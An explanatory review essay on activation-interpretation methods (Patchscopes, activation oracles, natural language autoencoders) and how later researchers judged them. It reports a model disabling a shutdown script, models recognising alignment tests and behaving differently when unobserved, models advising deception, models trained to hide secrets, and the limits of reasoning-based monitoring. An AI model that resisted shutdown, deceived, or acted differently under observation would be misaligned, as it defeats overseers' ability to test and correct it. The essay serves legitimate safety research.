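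Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve tasks, using GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and the probe on one, with no clear difference on the other five. Some of the results were:

| Fact to extract | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| A food's country of origin | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| A company's chief executive | 5.0% | 47.8% |
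| A country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| The sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| An object's general category | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The scoring favoured Patchscopes. The researchers tried every target layer and counted a success if any of them produced the right answer, while the probe made only one prediction. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very little for training a probe. Patchscopes' advantage was greatest in early layers. PAIR's essay shows eight of the tasks, and in four of them the probe did better than Patchscopes at some later layers, perhaps because activations there are mostly about the next token.

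The same team used Patchscopes to correct wrong answers. A model may correctly name the company that created Visual Basic Script and, when asked separately, that company's CEO, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The researchers took the activation at the end of this prompt, which probably encoded "Microsoft", and moved it back to the token just before "the company". The model could then complete "The current CEO of" with Microsoft already identified.

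On 46 such questions, this method reached 50% accuracy, against 19.57% when Vicuna 13B simply continued the text. Asking the model to think step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting, gave 35.71%. (That isn't a whole number of questions out of 46, so this score may come from a slightly different set.)

The comparison favored patching over chain-of-thought prompting. A question counted as correct if any pair of source and target layers worked, and Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, which allows up to 1,600 attempts. The chain-of-thought answers had to fit into 20 tokens, barely enough for one step. The researchers also knew in advance where each question divided into two parts. They call the result a proof of concept, and in their blog post Caciularu and Ghandeharioun warn against treating it as a general way to correct errors. Still, the result suggests that the model had often computed the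 intermediate answer, but too late or in the wrong place to use it.

### Whose knowledge is in the description?

Suppose researchers patch the activation for "States" into the prompt "The largest city in x" and the model generates "New York City". The activation may have contained the city, or it may have contained only the country, with the model recalling the city in the layers after the patch. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information, though their method ensures that the activation is the only thing carried over from the source prompt. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can produce the fact from the activation, but not that the activation already contained it.

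In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. By "privileged" they mean information that you can get only by looking inside a model, not by prompting it. They call the model under study the target and the model that describes its activations the verbalizer. Besides Patchscopes, they tested Latent Interpretation Tuning, which trains a verbalizer to answer questions about all of a layer's activations at once.

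They began with six of the twelve fact tasks. As a baseline, they gave the same model the input text and the question, with no activations at all. The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Latent Interpretation Tuning | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A model given the text "United States" can answer the currency question from its own training, without access to any activations. A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a verbalizer has extracted anything about the target model beyond the target's input text.

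The low score doesn't prove that Patchscopes fails to read activations, though. The baseline had the whole passage, while Patchscopes had only a single token's activation. The target and verbalizer were also copies of the same model, so the test could not distinguish information in the target from information in the verbalizer.

A verbalizer might do well just by recovering the input text from the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the text, then asked Llama the questions using only the reconstructions. Given a full layer of activations, this method matched Latent Interpretation Tuning on most tasks. Given a single activation, it did as well as Patchscopes on about half of them and much worse on the others. On identifying the sport an athlete plays, for example, the best reconstruction score was 0.49, against 0.73 for Patchscopes. Recovered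 text could explain much of what the verbalizers achieved, but the experiment doesn't show that they work this way.

The more informative experiments used facts that only one of the two models had learned. Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained a target model on their biographies. In one version, people might guess the attributes from the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes so that such guesses would usually be wrong. When the verbalizer was given activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

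In a third version, both the people and their attributes were fantasy, so the verbalizer could not guess them. The researchers varied which model had learned the facts. Averaging their results over the six attributes gives:

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | Latent Interpretation Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbalizer | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

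The scores were almost the same whether or not the target had learned the facts, provided the verbalizer had. If the verbalizers were reporting what the target had learned, the last row would be close to zero. Lucky guesses account for part of these scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in the last two rows and Patchscopes had many attempts. But luck cannot explain why the scores barely changed when the target had learned none of the facts. A simple probe on the target's activations averaged 0.25, which suggests that the activations did hold some of the facts.

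These experiments used models with about eight billion parameters and asked mostly factual questions, so larger verbalizers or other kinds of questions might give different results. Li and colleagues still think verbalizers are promising. They suggest testing them on inputs that the target and verbalizer would respond to differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer.

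The "Alexander the Great" example holds up fairly well against this criticism. The same verbalizer describes every layer, so its background knowledge alone cannot explain why the descriptions change from Britain to a Greek ruler. The details in each description are less trustworthy, since the model may have filled them in after the patch. The risk of being misled is greater for someone who reads a single description as a report of what a model knows, especially if a different model wrote it.

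### Honest and deceptive advice

Reading activations appeals to alignment researchers because a model's answers may not show everything it has learned. Yuan, Guerard and Lepori (2024) found in *Who's asking?* that harmful content can remain in the hidden layers of safety-trained models even when their answers are safe.

In *Think Before You Lie* (March 2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what leads a model to recommend deception. Four of the nine researchers, including Dixon and Wattenberg, had written or helped with PAIR's essay on Patchscopes.

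The researchers gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either giving the teammate credit or accepting the praise. The researchers either recorded its choice immediately or first had it reason for a set number of sentences, up to 64. The test measures whether a model advises someone else to deceive. A model that gives honest advice might still deceive people when it acts for itself, and the researchers accept that their test doesn't capture what a model would do under pressure.

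Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often as the consequences of being honest got worse. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. The pattern held across several families of open models, including Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

Gemma 27B's written reasoning did not reliably predict whether its advice would be honest or deceptive. The researchers took reasoning texts, half leading to honest advice and half to deceptive, cut each one off before it revealed the decision, and asked another model, Gemini 3 Flash, to predict the outcome. Gemini was right for about 97% of the texts that led to honest advice but only about 53% of those that led to deceptive advice. Many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons, although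 Gemma was more than 90% confident in its final choice. These results suggest that having time to find good arguments for honesty doesn't fully explain why reasoning makes a model more honest. If it did, a reader should be able to predict the advice from the reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance, which understates how informative the written reasoning is. Gemini wrongly predicted deception in only about 3% of the honest cases, so on this evenly divided sample its predictions of deception would have been right about 95% of the time. But anyone monitoring a model this way would miss nearly half the deceptive cases. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker basis for oversight as newer models solve harder problems without writing out their steps.

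Since the content of the reasoning didn't fully explain its effect, Yuan and colleagues tested how stable the answers were. They paraphrased the dilemmas, had the models reason again from scratch, and added random noise to the activations. All three changes flipped deceptive answers more often than honest ones. They propose that honest answers occupy a large region of a model's activation space, while deceptive answers occupy smaller, more fragile regions. On this view, reasoning moves the model around the space, and the model tends to end up in the larger region.

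The flips alone are weak evidence for this picture. Suppose a model gives honest advice on 80% of its attempts at a dilemma. A deceptive first answer then has an 80% chance of flipping on the next attempt, and an honest one only a 20% chance, whatever the shape of the activation space. The researchers have some better evidence. They had a model answer after each sentence of its reasoning, and used equal numbers of cases that ended in a switch to honesty and in a switch to deception. Even then, runs of honest answers were longer than runs of deceptive ones.

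They also tested the shape of the regions directly. They took the activations at the end of two pieces of reasoning that had led to the same choice, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether the model kept favouring that choice along the way. Gemma 3 12B did so on all 192 paths between honest answers but on only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. Qwen 3 4B showed no difference until the researchers added noise, and then only a small one. At the highest noise level, it kept favouring the same choice on 172 honest paths and 164 deceptive ones.

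The effect of reasoning on a particular dilemma depends heavily on the model. The researchers compared pairs of models on the dilemmas where reasoning changed at least one model's response from deceptive to honest. Both models changed in this way on only about 17% of those dilemmas. A developer who finds that reasoning makes one model's advice honest in a given situation therefore cannot assume that it will do the same for another model.

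## How have other researchers used and judged this work?

Other researchers have cited PAIR's work, built on it and tested newer methods against it. A citation may only supply background, though, and researchers often choose a baseline because they expect to beat it. Their papers usually deal with one method at a time, so PAIR's influence as a team is hard to judge. Patchscopes is the clearest example, because later researchers have used it in all three ways.

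### Training a model to read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, whereas a Patchscope needs no training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) based their oracles directly on Latent Interpretation Tuning, the trained method in Li and colleagues' experiments. They list Patchscopes and a similar method, SelfIE, among the early approaches, and use Patchscopes as their untrained baseline.

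To ask about three activations from a film review, a user might write "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark holds a place for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the method scales the activation v to the length of the placeholder's own activation h, then adds the two:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

A Patchscope would replace h entirely. Karvonen and colleagues also tried this, but the activations at those positions grew as much as 100,000-fold during training. They trained the oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after an activation.

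They then tested it on models that researchers had trained to conceal something:

| What the oracle had to find | Result |
|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never states | 21% correct, against 4% for the best earlier method that used internals |
| A coded instruction that the model secretly follows | 59%, against 52% |
| The user's gender, which the model relies on but denies knowing | Better than the best earlier method that used internals |
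| The kind of bad advice a model had learned to give, such as risky financial tips | 2 out of 5, the same as a rival tool |

On one of the first three tasks, a method that used only prompts beat the oracle. On the last task, 2 out of 5 was close to the highest possible score, because higher marks required noticing that a model behaved badly in general, and only one of the six models behaved that way to any significant extent.

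The rival tool in that task did as well as the trained oracle, and it includes an untrained Patchscope. It takes the difference between a model's activations before and after the extra training, and an auditing agent reads the Patchscope's output for that difference. The tool also adds the difference to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect. It needs about 100 trial outputs to find the right strength, while the oracle needed no such tuning.

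Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt Li and colleagues' test with invented people, using facts that the target model had learned but the oracle had not. With open models, the untrained baseline got about 5% of the answers right and the fully trained oracle about 14%. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared an answer, so guessing would rarely work. This partly answers Li and colleagues' criticism, because the oracle could not have recalled the answers from its own training. But the success is modest, since the target models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly.

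These comparisons may also slightly understate how well Patchscopes performs, because the baseline received the oracle's style of question rather than a prompt designed to draw out a description. On a separate set of yes-or-no tasks, the untrained models scored close to chance, and Karvonen and colleagues suspected that the prompt format was the reason.

The trained oracles have also drawn criticism. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they give answers too vague to prove wrong, and confidently make up details when the user presses for specifics. It attributes many of their apparent successes to "text inversion", or recovering text from activations, which Li and colleagues had already raised as a concern.

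Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these faults. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. To answer them, an oracle given only activations from the first half has to use information beyond that text. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their own set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They call the gain in capability marginal, although the answers became more specific, and report that oracles still often make things up.

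They also found that one earlier criticism was too harsh. In a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its underlying scores were more informative. When one flattering case was compared with one ordinary case, the scores favoured "Yes" more strongly for the flattering one about 83% of the time. Repeated sampling also helped. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but they discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

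### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Training an oracle on questions and answers requires examples where researchers already know what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) avoided this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They score a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

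Both models begin as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and produces its own estimate, ĥ. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers start by training both models on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. After that, they repeat a loop. The verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and each description earns a reward based on

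r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Without any human labeling, reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, and ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

The researchers measure success by the share of the variance that the pair recovers:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many examples. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The preliminary training reached 0.3 to 0.4. The full loop reached 0.6 to 0.8, so its remaining error was 20% to 40% of the error from always outputting h̄.

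The two models might develop a private code, so a description could score well without meaning what it appears to mean. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to come from their ordinary meaning.

Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that, well before the model wrote any Russian, it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

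The descriptions also suggested that the model often suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this suspicion 16% of the time in a test for destructive actions during coding, though the model never voiced it. In ordinary conversations, the signs appeared less than 1% of the time. No one can directly observe what the model suspects, but the measure changed as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied the conditions. For example, it tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic.

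The descriptions contain many false details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other means. Errors about a model's reasoning are much harder to spot than errors about a text.

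In another test, an AI auditor had to discover why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Without access to the model's training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Li and colleagues' question about whose knowledge a description contains also applies here, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model and could have drawn the reason from its own training rather than from the activations. This matters little for auditing, where the reason is useful from either source, but it weakens the result as evidence that the activations contained the reason.

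Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite Patchscopes and SelfIE as evidence that untrained models can describe activations to some extent, but call supervised training "substantially more effective". One of them, Adam Pearce, also co-wrote Patchscopes. Patchscopes is one of several precursors to their work, and the idea of rebuilding the activation has other origins. Fabien Roger, who advised the project, had proposed a similar design with Ryan Greenblatt in 2023, and Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

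### Google DeepMind's practical turn

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which is separate from PAIR, has also put more weight on usefulness. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The team would check its progress with proxy tasks, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals involving future models.

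The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For the first half of 2024, it worked on making them reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features, and learned little about whether they were useful. When it then tried them on tasks, the researchers expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of. Simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. These methods use contrasting examples to find a direction for the concept, much as TCAV does.

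Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the subtracted direction might have affected the model's behaviour in other ways, though they doubt it.

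Another of their cases needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they edited the prompt to give shutdown priority, it always complied. LIT users work in much the same way when they edit a model's input and check how its output changes.

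PAIR, however, designed its tools to help developers and subject experts with models they already use, whereas Nanda and colleagues choose tasks for what they might reveal about future systems. These researchers distinguish their approach from "applied interpretability", where a present-day use is the goal in itself. Most of PAIR's debugging work would count as applied interpretability.

There is some evidence of personal influence. Nanda and colleagues thank Martin Wattenberg for comments on a draft, and they name Been Kim, TCAV's first author, among people who "articulated these points before we did" and influenced them. They don't specify which of her arguments they mean or credit PAIR as a team. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists both Kim and Nanda under pragmatic interpretability, but the list also includes the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief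 executive, Dario Amodei, so it is weak evidence that Kim and Nanda belong to a common school.

The new approach has critics within AI safety. In a reply to the announcement, one argued that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should work this way, but think too many already do. They also recognise a danger in their own method, because a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a proxy task and still miss strategic deception.

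### Salience maps and the two research communities

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first used the name "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he chose it partly to separate the study of circuits, groups of components that together perform a task, from salience methods. Researchers were growing sceptical of those methods at the time, partly because of Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks.

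Mechanistic researchers later adopted gradient-based scores as one of their own tools. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes attribution and concept-based methods, which include salience maps and TCAV, as still widely used. It says they can complement mechanistic analysis and sometimes replace it. The review defends the general approach, but it doesn't settle whether any particular salience map is faithful.

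Olah and his colleagues first studied image models. When they turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where researchers had been publishing analyses since at least 2016 and already trained probes, studied individual neurons and intervened on activations. Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, often because they feared that AI posed an existential risk, and they shared their findings mostly on blogs and forums. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods.

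Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" now often identifies a researcher's community rather than a method. Their example is a popular guide in which Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not a well-known paper that used patching to edit a model's knowledge.

PAIR's researchers have a place in both mechanistic interpretability and the older tradition of language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the BERT illusion paper on the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, and they place a 2019 study led by Ian Tenney, who later led the LIT paper, in the older tradition. Mechanistic researchers, including Makelov and colleagues in their paper on patching, also adopted the BERT paper's phrase "interpretability illusion".

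Accounts of the divide differ on what the two sides have in common. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes them as "united by the same goal: AI safety". Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that concern about catastrophic risk set the newcomers apart, while the wider field shares scientific curiosity and a sense of social responsibility. Their account fits PAIR's mostly practical work better.

### What language researchers think is missing

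People often complain that interpretability research rarely helps anyone build better models. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested this using a citation network of 185,384 papers and a survey of 138 people in language research. They defined interpretability broadly, including studies of models' behaviour as well as their internals. The team had some connection to PAIR's work, as one member, Mor Geva, had co-written the Patchscopes paper.

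Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among survey respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 60% said it had given them research ideas. But the most influential interpretability papers were cited mainly as background, and 28 of the 50 most cited papers from other areas didn't draw heavily on any interpretability work. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, though not impossible. Interpretability researchers rated the field's contribution lower than others did.

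When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from the work, a unified, big-picture understanding came up in a quarter of the answers. The next most common complaints were that the work lacked practical use and didn't lead to better models. Some respondents wanted more user studies and more collaboration with experts in other fields. Mosbach and colleagues recommend that researchers "center humans" by using realistic tasks and testing their methods with people.

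This recommendation supports PAIR's general aim, but the survey didn't ask about PAIR's tools. The survey also couldn't show how well such tools serve the developers they are meant for, because only one respondent was a non-researcher working in industry.
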